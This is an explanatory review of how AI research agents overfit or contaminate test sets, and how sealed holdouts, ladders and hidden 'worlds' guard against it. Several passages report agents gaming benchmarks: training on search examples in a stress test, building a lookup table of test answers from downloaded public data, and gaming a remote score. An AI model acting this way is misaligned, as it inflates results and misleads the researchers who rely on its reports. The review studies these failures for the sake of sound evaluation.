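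Pretraining is the hardest problem for agents built on language models. The proof holds the agent fixed and lets the test items vary, but that assumption fails if the language model was trained on those items. The model may then propose methods that suit them, or reproduce memorized labels, without querying the evaluator. The same problem arises if an agent downloads a model that was pretrained on the test data.

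Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think their agents did not rely on memorised data. The agents improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and fresh agents did worse when the message describing the strategy became very short. They also banned pretrained models from their ImageNet task. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive and suggest using data collected after the language model's training ended.

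### How loose the guarantees are

An error of 20 points may be unlikely even when a guarantee allows it. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared the published guarantees for noisy answers with simple slicing. Even after the researchers tightened them, the guarantees were better than slicing only when both the data set and the number of questions were large.

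The guarantees may be weak because the proofs overestimate the error at each step, or because the worst case really is that bad. To find out, Rogers and colleagues attacked two of the methods with 5,000 items. When the evaluator simply added Gaussian noise to every answer, the attack produced an error within a factor of 2.5 of the guarantee, even with 50,000 questions. The proof for that method is therefore fairly tight, and the error would be much smaller only with a less hostile analyst. For Thresholdout, the error from the strongest attack they could devise was far below the guaranteed limit, and the gap widened as the number of questions grew, so either the proof is loose or a much stronger attack exists.

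Ordinary searches are far from the worst case, because the agent isn't trying to fit the test items and its methods resemble each other. Bertran and colleagues also cite work showing that reuse does less damage on tasks with many classes, and a theory about analysts who give most weight to recent results or stay close to earlier ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a score is well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. These are reasons to expect small errors, but a team can't use them to state a margin of error for a particular search.

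Rogers and colleagues provide such a margin with a method they call Guess and Check. It resembles Thresholdout, but the analyst submits a margin with the first estimate and may use any method to guess both. The evaluator accepts the guess if it agrees with the holdout closely enough. Suppose an agent claims an accuracy of 84%, give or take 4 points, and the holdout accuracy is 82.5%, with its own margin of 2.2 points. The two accuracies differ by 1.5 points, which is less than 4 − 2.2 = 1.8, so the evaluator confirms the claim. If the check fails, the evaluator returns a rounded holdout accuracy, and later checks become stricter.

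Good guesses use up little of the holdout, so a search that doesn't overfit keeps narrow margins. In the researchers' experiments, these margins were orders of magnitude narrower than the worst-case guarantees, and narrower than those from slicing even for modest data sets. The method also doesn't need a limit on the number of checks set in advance, because it spreads the total risk over an endless series of them. It still requires that the items be independent and that the agent have no other access to them.

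### Why the set is no longer sealed

A test set is no longer sealed once the agent gets any information from it during the search, because that information influences the agent's choices. The best method's score on the set still tends to be too high, and the guarantee only limits the size of that error.

Splitting the data is often better. With 5,000 items, the one-bit ladder gives a margin of 4.7 points for its seventh improvement. If the team uses 2,500 of them for the ladder and seals the rest, a single confirmatory run on the sealed half has a margin of 2.7 points. The ladder's answers will be noisier with half the items, so the agent may choose a somewhat worse method, but the team will know that method's accuracy more precisely. The final margin also doesn't depend on how many submissions the agent made, whether it kept to its limits, or what it learned about the other half. Using every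 item for the ladder makes sense mainly when the team needs reliable scores for the intermediate methods too.

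## How much agents overfit in practice

The guarantees for adaptive searches can allow an error of 20 points when the real error is one or two. Sealing part of the data also removes items that could have made the search scores more accurate. Whether sealing is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much damage a search does without it. Some experiments found almost none, while in others the search ended with a worse method than it started with.

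Part of the disagreement arises because "overfitting" covers two problems. The search score may overstate how good the chosen method is, or the search may drop a good method for a worse one that happened to score higher. Schneider and colleagues define both for automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings of a learning method. Suppose the default settings have a true error rate of 20%, and the search finds settings with a true rate of 15%. Both problems occur if the search then switches to settings with a true rate of 16% because their measured rate is only 12%.

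The overstatement is 16 − 12 = 4 points, which Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting. The damage is 16 − 15 = 1 point, which they call overtuning. To compare tasks, they divide the damage by the search's largest true gain, here 20 − 15 = 5 points. The result, 0.2, means the search lost a fifth of that gain. A result above 1 means the search ended worse than it began.

A search can overstate every score and still rank the methods correctly. For example, if every measured error rate is 4 points too low, the best method still has the lowest one.

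Measuring the overstatement requires care because one set of items may be harder than another. *FML-bench* defines a signed gap between validation and test results, which is positive for overfitting and negative if the test items are harder, but it also reports the gap's absolute value. Averaging absolute gaps can suggest overfitting where there is none, because chance alone produces an average absolute gap of 1.4 points for a method with 80% accuracy on two sets of 1,000 items.

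### Test sets that people reused for years

After researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedure. According to Fregonara, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The classifiers that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, in a roughly linear relationship. If the later improvements had been only overfitting, they should have disappeared on the new images. Most of the fall seems to have come from differences between the old and new images.

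In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of the Kaggle competitions they analysed and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The contestants had a good reason not to overfit, since they knew that hidden data would decide the final ranking. The result is therefore better evidence of how people behave with a sealed test set than without one.

### Agents with an ordinary search set

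Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents overfit as little as these human researchers. They gave Claude Opus eight tasks:

- predicting incomes from census records
- classifying synthetic gene data
- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- classifying images from CIFAR-10
- classifying images from ImageNet
- generating images
- modelling text
- predicting which chatbot replies people prefer

The agent worked for up to several hundred rounds per task. It saw each model's score on the search set, which held at least 5,000 examples, but not the examples themselves. The researchers' software also scored the models on held-out data of the same size. The two scores stayed close on all eight tasks.

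Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful methods are simple. A good method usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size, and these can encode little about the quirks of thousands of test items. If so, a very short description should be enough to recreate the method.

To check this, they took the 41 models that had set a new best score during the searches and had a fresh agent rebuild each one from a 32-token summary, without the search data or the original code. On the search set, 38 of the 41 rebuilt models beat the original or scored within 5% of it. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

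For one text model, the researchers shortened the summary step by step and gave each version to five fresh agents. The results held up at 16 tokens but became much worse at 8, when the summary no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the network.

The 5% threshold is loose because it is relative to the score. A fresh agent with 89.5% accuracy would count as matching an original with 94%, although it makes 75% more mistakes. On the census and film review tasks, the agents' first models reached 78.4% and 90.5% accuracy, and the final models in a parallel experiment reached 81.9% and 94.3%. Both improvements are smaller than 5% in relative terms, so the first models would have passed. Fresh agents without any summary would also have passed, with 79.2% and 91.1%.

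These two tasks accounted for eight of the 38 matches. The gene task is better evidence. Accuracy on it rose from 57% to 75%. Fresh agents given a summary matched the original all four times, while those without one reached only 62%.

In the parallel experiment, the researchers ran each of eight tasks three times with the one-bit ladder and three times with full scores. The one-bit runs did as well or slightly better on held-out data in all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between very different strategies, whose effects are large enough to notice without an exact score.

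In the one-bit runs on the five classification tasks, search and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, which is within the margins that the one-bit ladder guarantees. An error of that size is small for an agent that has improved a model by 18 points, but it would be serious for a team that claims an improvement of two points.

### Tuning on the test set itself

Fregonara and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied what happens when researchers tune directly on the test set. The practice is more common than textbooks suggest, partly because some benchmarks don't publish their test labels. RoBERTa's developers, for example, kept the version of the language model that scored best on the validation data and reported its score on the same data.

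The Delft researchers trained 36,000 models on five tasks, with eight network architectures per task. They repeated the experiment 30 times for each architecture. Each time, they made a new split of the data, drew 30 configurations at random and trained a model with each. They then compared the test scores of the model that had done best on the test set and the one that had done best on the validation set.

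On CIFAR-10, the two models had the same test accuracy in 48% of the repetitions, almost always because they were the same model. The share was 41% on MNIST-1D, a small artificial task, and 13% on MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 4,000 examples in total. The advantage from tuning on the test set was statistically significant on every task, but for most architectures it was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions.

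The ranking of the architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. The researchers conclude that the practice is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that authors should report it openly.

Comparing the effect with the standard deviation makes it look smaller than it is. Averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not a consistent advantage. On the two image tasks, the advantage was about half a standard deviation. If two equally good methods were each run 30 times and only one was tuned on the test set, that one would appear to win by about 1.9 standard errors, close to the usual threshold for significance.

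The Delft researchers acknowledge that such a comparison favours the method tuned on the test set. This is the normal situation with research agents, because an agent tunes its own method for hundreds of rounds and then compares it with a published baseline that nobody tuned on the same items.

The searches were also much more limited than an agent's. The program drew configurations at random, without using earlier scores, and could change only a few settings, such as the learning rate and the seed. When the researchers repeated one case with 100 configurations and more data, the two models were the same in 16 of 30 repetitions, compared with 17 before. This is reassuring about longer random searches, but less so about an agent that reads each score and rewrites the code.

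### Searches that ended worse than they began

Automated tuning has overfit more on small data sets. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs with both validation and test results. They found no overtuning in about 60% of the runs, but in about 10% the search ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one it tried.

These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which the search never improved the test result by more than 0.001 (0.1 percentage points of accuracy), because dividing by such small gains would make the relative measure meaningless. Ten per cent of the remaining runs is about 6% of all runs. The true share may be higher, because a search that never found a real improvement can also end with something worse than its starting point.

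One collection had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the runs showed some overtuning, and more than 15% of runs ended worse than they began.

Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 searches from one collection, each with 500 random configurations, to find out what causes overtuning. The odds of overtuning with 5,000 examples were about half those with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages each score over 25 splits of the data, lowered the odds by 38% compared with a single split. Flexible learning methods were much more prone to overtuning than a simple linear model. The odds also rose with the number of configurations tried, but levelled off about three quarters of the way through the search.

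The scores were also overstated much more when there was less data. With a single split, 500 examples leave only 100 to score each configuration. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that the winning linear classifier then scored about 3.0 points too high, compared with 0.5 points with 5,000 examples.

Adaptive searches, which use earlier scores to choose the next configuration, overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost about a quarter less when they did. Schneider and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which an adaptive search produced more inflated scores than random search but still found slightly better configurations.

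### The AIRA2 experiment

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2 partly because earlier research agents stopped improving, or got worse, when they searched for longer. Toledo and colleagues studied those agents and found that choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points, because the agents had found better solutions than the ones they submitted.

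AIRA2 guards against overfitting by using a fixed 80/10/10 split into training, search and selection data, hiding labels, scoring outside the agents' containers, and making the final choice with the selection set. The researchers compared this protocol on 30 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench with a version in which agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. They measured each agent's percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is the top.

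| Result | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank after 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| Percentile rank after 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |
| Runs with any medal after 72 hours | 61.1% | 47.5% | 13.6 |
| Runs with a gold medal after 72 hours | 36.7% | 32.7% | 4.0 |

In the paper's text, the researchers report gains in percentile rank of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. These numbers don't match their table, but the discrepancy is small compared with the standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each figure. With either set of figures, the protocol helped a great deal, and more as the search went on. Without it, running the search for two more days on eight processors brought no improvement.

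The difference in gold medals is within the margin of error, so the protocol may do more to prevent poor submissions than to produce outstanding ones. AIRA2 achieved these gains even though it never trains on the 20% of the data that it sets aside.

### Noise or memorisation

Toledo and colleagues attributed the decline of the earlier agents to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noise in the evaluation instead. They argue that if an agent is overfitting the search set, and its final submission is also chosen by search score, its test results should eventually get worse. In their experiment, test results kept improving when submissions were chosen this way. Choosing by the untouched selection set was only marginally better.

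Scoring methods on different test splits can make comparisons much less precise, even without any memorisation. Suppose two methods each have an accuracy of 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items. If both are scored on the same 1,000 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.0 point. If each method gets its own 1,000 items, the standard error rises to 1.8 points, because an easy set of items helps only one of them. An agent using separate splits would need more than three times as many items per method for the same precision.

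The researchers' term "noise" also covers plain errors, such as the scoring bug that gave any prediction a perfect score. The bug occurred because the agent's code stored the outcomes as names but configured the scoring function for numbers.

The evidence against memorisation is good but incomplete. Choosing methods with a separate selection set might not have helped much even if all of them had fitted the search data to some degree, because the search set had already shaped every candidate. Steady improvement on the test set shows that real progress outweighed any damage from this fitting, but the search scores may still have been too high. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem when agents have more computing power.

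The experiment also can't show which safeguard mattered, because the comparison version lacked all of them. The marginal benefit of the separate selection set suggests it contributed little. The rest of the gain could come from the fixed split, the hidden labels, the external scoring or a combination of them. Removing one safeguard at a time would show how much each contributes.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and EPFL, gives some independent support to the fixed split. It measured how much agents lose on MLE-bench by choosing their own final submission. With many independent sessions over 24 hours, the submission with the best validation score ranked 6.8 percentile points below the one with the best test score. With one agent working for the whole 24 hours, the loss was only 1.9 points. The researchers suggest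 the loss is smaller because a single agent reuses the same validation procedure, which makes its scores easier to compare.

In another test on 14 competitions, the loss was 2.8 points for a single agent and 9.7 points for three parallel agents that sent each other messages. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the submission with the best test score also leads partly by luck. Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test whether a common validation split would have reduced the rest.

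### When agents can reach the answers

In a stress test by Bertran and colleagues, agents overfitted badly when they could read the labelled search examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. The researchers also shrank the search set for five of the eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 (from 5,000 images to 200) and ImageNet (from 25,000 to 500).

The researchers examined 102 models that had set a new best score. For 38 of them, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result. The agents had trained on the search examples, sometimes mixing them into the training data and sometimes training only on them in a final phase.

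Fresh agents couldn't reproduce these gains. They received summaries of up to 128 tokens, and the researchers flagged a model if its original validation score was more than 5% better than the fresh agent's. They flagged all 38 overfitted models and six of the other 64. Some of the six may not be false alarms, since a model whose score was overstated by 8% counted as honest in this test.

A reproduction check of this kind is useful because it needs no extra data, but it can't replace a sealed set because it misses ordinary selection bias. In the example of the 150 equally good methods, the winner scored 83.3% with a true accuracy of 80%. The score overstates the accuracy by 4.1% in relative terms, which is too small for the check to flag.

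The stress test changed the instruction and the access together, so its results can't be used to separate their effects. Agents also trained on the search data in the three tasks where its size stayed the same, so the misuse didn't depend on small search sets.

Agents can overfit even without being told to win at all costs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, and beat the published record on 11 of them. When they read the solution code, they found problems in five of the 11.

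- In a task on financial reports, the agent downloaded the public data set, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a record of 0.78.
- In a task on resolving pronouns, the agent trained on data that included the test examples.
- In a programming task, the agent used a language model that had probably seen the benchmark during training.
- In two tasks on comparing sentences, it chose models that other developers had already trained on nearly the same problem.

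AIRA2 hid the labels in its own system, but the agents could find some of them on the internet. The six sound results came mostly from tasks in which the agents trained models from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules.

### Why the findings differ

The amount of data and the size of the real differences between methods explain much of the contrast between the studies. The table gives the chance that a test ranks two methods in the wrong order, assuming that on 10% of the items one method is right and the other is wrong. A tie counts as half an error.

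| True difference in accuracy | 100 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 44% | 31% | 13% | 1% |
| 1 point | 38% | 16% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 3 points | 17% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Many of the searches that Schneider and colleagues examined belong on the left of this table. They scored configurations on a few hundred items, and the configurations often differed very little, so which one was selected depended largely on chance. The gene task of Bertran and colleagues belongs on the right, with 20,000 items and a total improvement of about 18 points. Picking the best of 50 equally good methods on that many items would overstate the score by at most about 0.7 points, which is small compared with the improvement.

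An agent can move from the easy case to the hard one during a single search, because improvements usually start large and become smaller while the number of items in the search set stays the same. A set that ranks the first ten methods reliably may be too small to rank the last hundred. This is another reason to be suspicious of a long series of tiny gains at the end of a search.

An agent's access to the data can matter more than either. An agent that sees only a score has to fit the data indirectly, while one that can read the labelled examples can train on them and raise its score immediately. A larger search set doesn't prevent this. Agents that make their own splits and report their own scores fall in between, since their scores can be inaccurate through bad luck or a bug even if they never train on the wrong data.

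Incentives affect whether an agent uses the access it has. In their ordinary runs, Bertran and colleagues told the agents to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. The program in the Delft experiment drew settings at random and could not exploit anything. But a neutral instruction is a weak safeguard. AIRA2's agents looked up answers without any encouragement, and the agents in the weak-to-strong study gamed a remote score that gave them no direct access to the labels.

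These findings justify a looser rule for reusing test data when steering a search than when reporting its result. An agent that compares methods on 20,000 hidden items and is looking for gains of several points can reuse those items hundreds of times and will usually still choose well. A team that wants to claim a one-point gain over a baseline needs data that the search didn't use, because reuse may overstate the result by as much as the gain itself.

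The reassuring studies can't replace such a test either. Bertran and colleagues knew that their agents' scores were accurate only because they could compare them with scores on data withheld from the agents. Another team can't tell from its search scores alone whether its own search was also harmless.

Sealing data does the least harm when the dataset is large, which is also when it is least needed. With 50,000 items, a team can seal half of them and still rank its methods well. With 500, every sealed item makes an already noisy search noisier. According to Schneider and colleagues, an earlier study of automated tuning by Lévesque found that setting aside a separate selection set led to worse configurations, because less data remained for the search. Repeated cross-validation can recover some of the lost precision if the team can train each method many times.

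## What a sealed test leaves unproven

Suppose a team seals 5,000 items before the search, freezes its method, registers the analysis and makes one confirmatory run. The new method scores 84% and the baseline 81%, and on 10% of the items exactly one of the two is right. The standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is 2.1 to 3.9 points. The result supports only the claim that this frozen method beats this baseline by roughly that much, on this metric and on data drawn the same way as the sealed items.

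A claim that agents improved a model is incomplete without the baseline and the measurement conditions, because changing either can change the conclusion. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 104 hours to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On a held-out suite that the agents didn't know existed, the model's average score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, while the developer's instruction-trained version scored 47.9. The 39-point gain over the starting model is hardly in doubt, but the 0.3-point lead over the developer's version is doubtful. On the development suite, the agents' model led by 67.3 to 66.5 in the final measurement but trailed by 66.1 to 66.4 under the settings used during the search, which capped answers at a shorter length. These results suggest that the two models perform about equally well.

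### Other seeds, other data, larger models

A result from one trained model is weak evidence of how the method performs with other seeds. *ADMET-EvO* (2026), an agent that predicts how drugs behave in the body, can use an experiment to repeat a comparison with extra paired seeds instead of trying something new. Pairing gives the method and the baseline the same seeds, so some of the luck cancels out. Likewise, the 48.2 came from a single campaign, and another campaign with the same four agents might have produced a different result.

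A gain on one collection of data also does not show what will work on another. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve predictions for 36 properties of molecules from three benchmark collections. Each search could change only the description of the molecules, the model code or the training data. They then froze the best configuration from each search, retrained it and scored it once on held-out molecules. The table gives the average percentage improvement over the baseline, first on the search data and then on the held-out data.

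| Collection | Description | Model code | Added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC (22 properties) | 1.3 → 0.1 | 4.1 → 0.3 | 3.2 → 1.3 |
| MoleculeNet (10) | 2.0 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 2.3 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Polaris (4) | 2.8 → −1.4 | 6.6 → 4.2 | 2.2 → −1.9 |

On TDC, new training data helped most and work on the model code gained almost nothing, but someone who had tested only on Polaris would have concluded that agents should work on the model code.

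It is harder to test whether an improvement holds at larger scale, because large experiments are expensive. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), 36% of the agent's first 42 ideas for a better image classifier succeeded on CIFAR-10, but only two of the 18 ideas it tried on the full ImageNet did. The better of those two raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent tried different ideas at each stage, and the easiest improvements may have come first, so the drop in success rate doesn't measure how often an idea that works on CIFAR-10 also works on ImageNet.

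Many benchmarks test agents on smaller versions of research problems. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned 1,000 machine-learning papers into research tasks. One paper's test of a new network design on ImageNet became a test on the much smaller ImageNet-50. On ten of the tasks that needed less compute, agents beat the original paper's method in 84% of attempts when they had its code and in 74% when they started from scratch. Because the agents were compared with a reproduced method in a reduced experiment, these results don't show that their methods would win at the original size. The scores also average a visible and a hidden half of each evaluation, so they are only partly held-out results.

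Tests at a larger scale have had mixed results. The methods from the August 2026 alignment study kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the weak-to-strong method tried at production scale showed no clear gain.

Changing the language model that runs an agent is a cheaper test. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents rewrote their own code with one model, and the researchers then ran the new code with another. On SWE-bench Verified, two rewritten agents solved 83.3% and 85.0% of tasks, compared with 81.7% for the original. With the two models swapped, the figures were 79.2% and 76.7%, compared with 75.0%. All six percentages fit 120 attempts, which would make the gains two to five tasks each. None of these gains is convincing alone, but the rewritten agents did better than the original in all four comparisons.

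### The metric and the explanation

Sealed items can't reveal a bad metric, because the evaluator applies the same metric to them. Zhou and colleagues note that IFEval, a common test of instruction following, covers only instructions that a program can verify. A model could get better at keeping to a word limit without getting any better at being tactful, and its score on fresh IFEval items would still rise. A second kind of metric, such as ratings by people who don't know which model wrote the answer, would test whether the model had become better at following instructions in general.

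Explaining a gain requires separate experiments, because a final method usually contains several changes and the sealed score measures only their combined effect. The team can remove one change at a time and score each variant. If the team fixes the list of variants before the confirmatory run, scoring them reduces precision only slightly.

Ning and colleagues partly did this in the molecule study by letting each search change only one part of the program. They also ran a standard automated tuning tool on Polaris with as many trials as the agent had. The tool gained 0.6% to 1.0%, compared with the agent's 4.2%, and they conclude that ordinary tuning can't reproduce what the agent did. But the agent's code averaged the predictions of models trained with several seeds, while the tool returned a single model. Averaging is a well-known way to reduce error and could explain much of the difference.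 Giving the tool the same averaging would show whether it does.

The agents in Zhou and colleagues' study couldn't call a stronger model for help, but they trained on public data. The publishers of that data had used stronger models to produce much of it, so the final score doesn't show how much of the gain came from the agents' research and how much came from the data.

### Shortcuts that survive a random split

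*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines shortcuts as spurious rules that hold within the training data's distribution but fail in the real world. Suppose most of the true articles in a fake-news corpus come from one news agency and most of the false ones from other sites, so that the agency's name gives the right label 95% of the time. A random split spreads this flaw about evenly across the training, search and sealed parts, so a classifier that only looks for the name will score about 95% on all three. A larger sealed set makes the team more certain of that score, but the classifier would do no better than chance if true and false articles came from the same sites.

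Duplicates cause a related error. If the corpus contains several copies of an article, a random split will often put some in the training set and others in the sealed test set, and a model can then label the sealed copies from memory.

One way to look for shortcuts is to train a model on information that shouldn't be enough for the task. If the model does well, the benchmark is flawed. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, includes classifiers trained only on the metadata. The idea comes from research on whether one sentence follows from another, where models given only the second sentence did much better than chance. These probes need little enough compute to run before the search, but they find only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

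Splitting the data by source can help. If several sites publish both true and false articles, the team can put all the articles from some of those sites in the sealed test set, where a classifier that relies on site names will fail. But if all the true articles come from one agency, no split can separate truth from origin, and the team needs other data.

### Test sets the model already knows

Even when a test set is sealed from the team and the agent, the language model they use may have been trained on it if the test set was already public.

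Some studies reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, made Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. The gains appeared mainly on public test sets such as MATH-500 and AIME, and seldom in other models such as Llama. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the models any. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included test problems.

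To check, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Long arithmetic differs from contest mathematics, so the type of problem may explain part of the contrast. The case is still a warning about comparing a method with a baseline that starts from the same model, because training may bring out answers that the model had already learned but hadn't been giving.

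An agent can also contaminate the training data by accident. In the molecule study, Ning and colleagues let agents look for outside measurements, and a filter rejected any file containing more than 5% of the test molecules for a property. It rejected three files, which contained 64%, 88% and 89% of the test molecules. Training on them would have given the models many of the test answers. The filter needs the test molecules' structures, but not their labels, so an agent that learns which files were rejected also learns a little about the sealed inputs. The filter is still worth using because it prevents a much larger leak.

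### Three ways to make a harder test

Each of the following remedies deals with a different weakness of an ordinary sealed set.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new data | Memory of the items, if collection begins after the language model's training | Repeating the old procedure repeats its shortcuts, and labels may be expensive |
| Generate data after freezing the method | Memory of the items, and any influence of the items on the method | The generator may have regularities that real data lack |
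| Vary the true answer across many hidden datasets | Recalled or guessed answers, and methods that suit only one dataset | The variations include only what the builders thought of |

Varying the true answer matters most when the answer is a fact the agent can look up. For example, the Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV (a unit of particle mass). An agent that ignored its data and reported 125 GeV would be right no matter how much new data was collected.

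### HEP-Ex-Bench

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on simulated particle collisions in which the Higgs boson may have a mass of, say, 115 GeV. An agent has up to 7.5 hours, web access and one public dataset to write an analysis program. The researchers then freeze the program and rerun it without network access on many hidden datasets, which they call sealed worlds. The true values and the behaviour of the simulated detector, which has 13 versions, vary between worlds, and some worlds contain no Higgs signal.

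Two of the four tasks are to determine the Higgs boson's mass and its width, each with a production rate. The other two are to correct the detector's measurements of leptons (here electrons and muons) and of jets, which are sprays of particles. The results use 40 sealed worlds for the mass, 30 for the width, 10 for leptons and 10 for jets, although the paper's appendix gives 32 for jets.

The score depends on the reported uncertainty as well as the reported value. If x is the reported value, σ its uncertainty and t the truth, then z = (x − t)/σ is the error in units of the stated uncertainty. The penalty on one world is

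Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + (z² − 1)/2,

where σ_ref is the uncertainty of an expert's analysis of the same world. The evaluator averages the penalties, adds smaller ones for bias across worlds and for flaws in the method, and converts the total into a share of the expert's score, e^(−2Δ). A score of 50% means the analysis is about as good as the expert's would be with half the data.

Under this rule, an agent can't gain by claiming too much precision. If it measures as well as the expert but reports half the proper uncertainty, the first term falls by 0.69 and the second rises by 1.5 on average, so the score drops to about 20%. If it reports twice the proper uncertainty, the score drops to about 53%.

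Novák and colleagues ran eleven models nine times on each task. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%, while no open-weight model exceeded 10%. Scores varied widely between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49%, but its best session reached 89%. The researchers also added physics background and an expert's plan to the instructions, but the plan did not help the five leading models. Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them.

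A single hidden dataset would miss several kinds of failure. In a world with the usual mass of 125 GeV, a program that always reports 125 scores better than the expert, because it has no measurement error. A program fitted too closely to the public dataset may look right in a similar world. If every result is too high by half its uncertainty, one test can't distinguish this bias from chance, but over 40 worlds the combined error is 0.5 × √40, or about 3.2 standard errors.

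The researchers simulated seven kinds of bad analysis to find out how many worlds are enough. With one world, a bad analysis beat the expert in up to 35% of trials. With ten worlds, the rate was at most about 3%, and with twenty it was below 0.5%.

They also planted flaws in the expert's program for the Higgs mass task.

| Flaw | Score, relative to the expert |
|---|---|
| Reports three times the proper uncertainty | 88% |
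| Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| Understates its uncertainties | 34% |
| Skips the lepton calibration | 4% |
| Reports a memorised value | under 1% |

The evaluator recomputes uncertainties from the submitted statistical model, which probably explains why overstating them in the report lowers the score so little. The 76% is more troubling, because a program that ignores part of its data scores higher than any agent's average. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an analysis is sound.

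Even a sealed test with 40 worlds can't check for a problem that none of them contains. On the jet task, six sessions of Gemini 4 Argon scored above the expert, mostly because they reported uncertainties about half as large. The expert's larger uncertainties allow for errors in the physics simulation, but every sealed world comes from much the same simulation. The evaluator therefore penalised a precaution that real data may require. Novák and colleagues propose adding worlds made with other simulators.

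The researchers keep the worlds and the code that builds them private, and offer to score new programs on request. Each score they report uses those worlds again, but they can generate new ones.

### Testing an agent's decisions

In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's choices during a search hold up afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on ten tasks from Matbench, a public benchmark of materials properties. Four tasks give only the chemical formula, and six also give the crystal structure. For each group, one search changed the hand-made descriptors, another the prediction model, and a third the learned encodings of the elements. A seventh search, for the formula tasks only, changed the training data. Each search made about 100 attempts, for a total of 701.

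The agent saw only average scores from five-fold cross-validation on the training data. The researchers froze the winning code from each search, retrained it on all the training data and scored it once on a holdout set whose labels the agent couldn't read.

On nine of the ten tasks, the option that scored best in the search also scored best on the holdout. Matching search choices to holdout results at random would give 2.3 agreements on average, and nine or more in only four of 2,880 possible arrangements. Of 75 pairs of options that didn't tie, the search and the holdout ranked 67 (89.3%) in the same order. The holdout also overturned the finding that new encodings of the elements helped on the structure tasks, where they had gained 1.4% in the search but lost 3.0% on the holdout.

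The one disagreement between the search and the holdout doesn't prove that the search was wrong. It occurred on the smallest of the six structure tasks, with 128 held-out cases, where the baseline's error was 25.53 and the agent's choice had an error of 26.11. The search scores for this task came from about 500 cases, so the holdout result may be less reliable.

After seeing the holdout results, the researchers combined the best descriptors with the best model for the structure tasks. The average improvement rose to 26.3%, from 19.0% for the best single change. The 26.3% isn't a sealed result, because the idea for the combination came from the holdout scores. The bias is probably small, since they tried only one combination and tuned nothing.

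They also tested an explanation for the success of the structural descriptors. For two tasks, they changed only the model's inputs. Adding nine structural descriptors to the original 132 inputs cut the errors by 17% and 22%, while adding 216 more numbers derived from the formula increased both errors. This is good evidence that the structural information helped and that more inputs alone would not have been enough.

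### The cost of reserving data

The agent cannot train on sealed items or use them to compare methods. In the molecule study, the researchers held out 10% of the MoleculeNet data and 20% of the Polaris data. If a tenfold increase in training data halves a model's error, then training on 80% of the data instead of all of it raises an error of 20% to about 21.4%. A team that only wants the best model might reasonably object to holding out data.

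Much of that loss is temporary. After the confirmatory run, the team can retrain the frozen method on all the data, including the sealed items. The resulting model is untested, but a method usually does at least as well with more data, so the sealed score is a cautious estimate of its performance. In the materials study, Ning and colleagues recovered part of the loss before the test by retraining on the data that had guided the search.

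If an agent makes a bad choice because it had too few search items, retraining can't repair it. But a team also can't recover the effort it wastes on an improvement that isn't real. On TDC, work on the model code did better on the search scores, but the new training data helped more on held-out molecules. Without those molecules, the researchers would have had good reason to focus next on the wrong kind of work.

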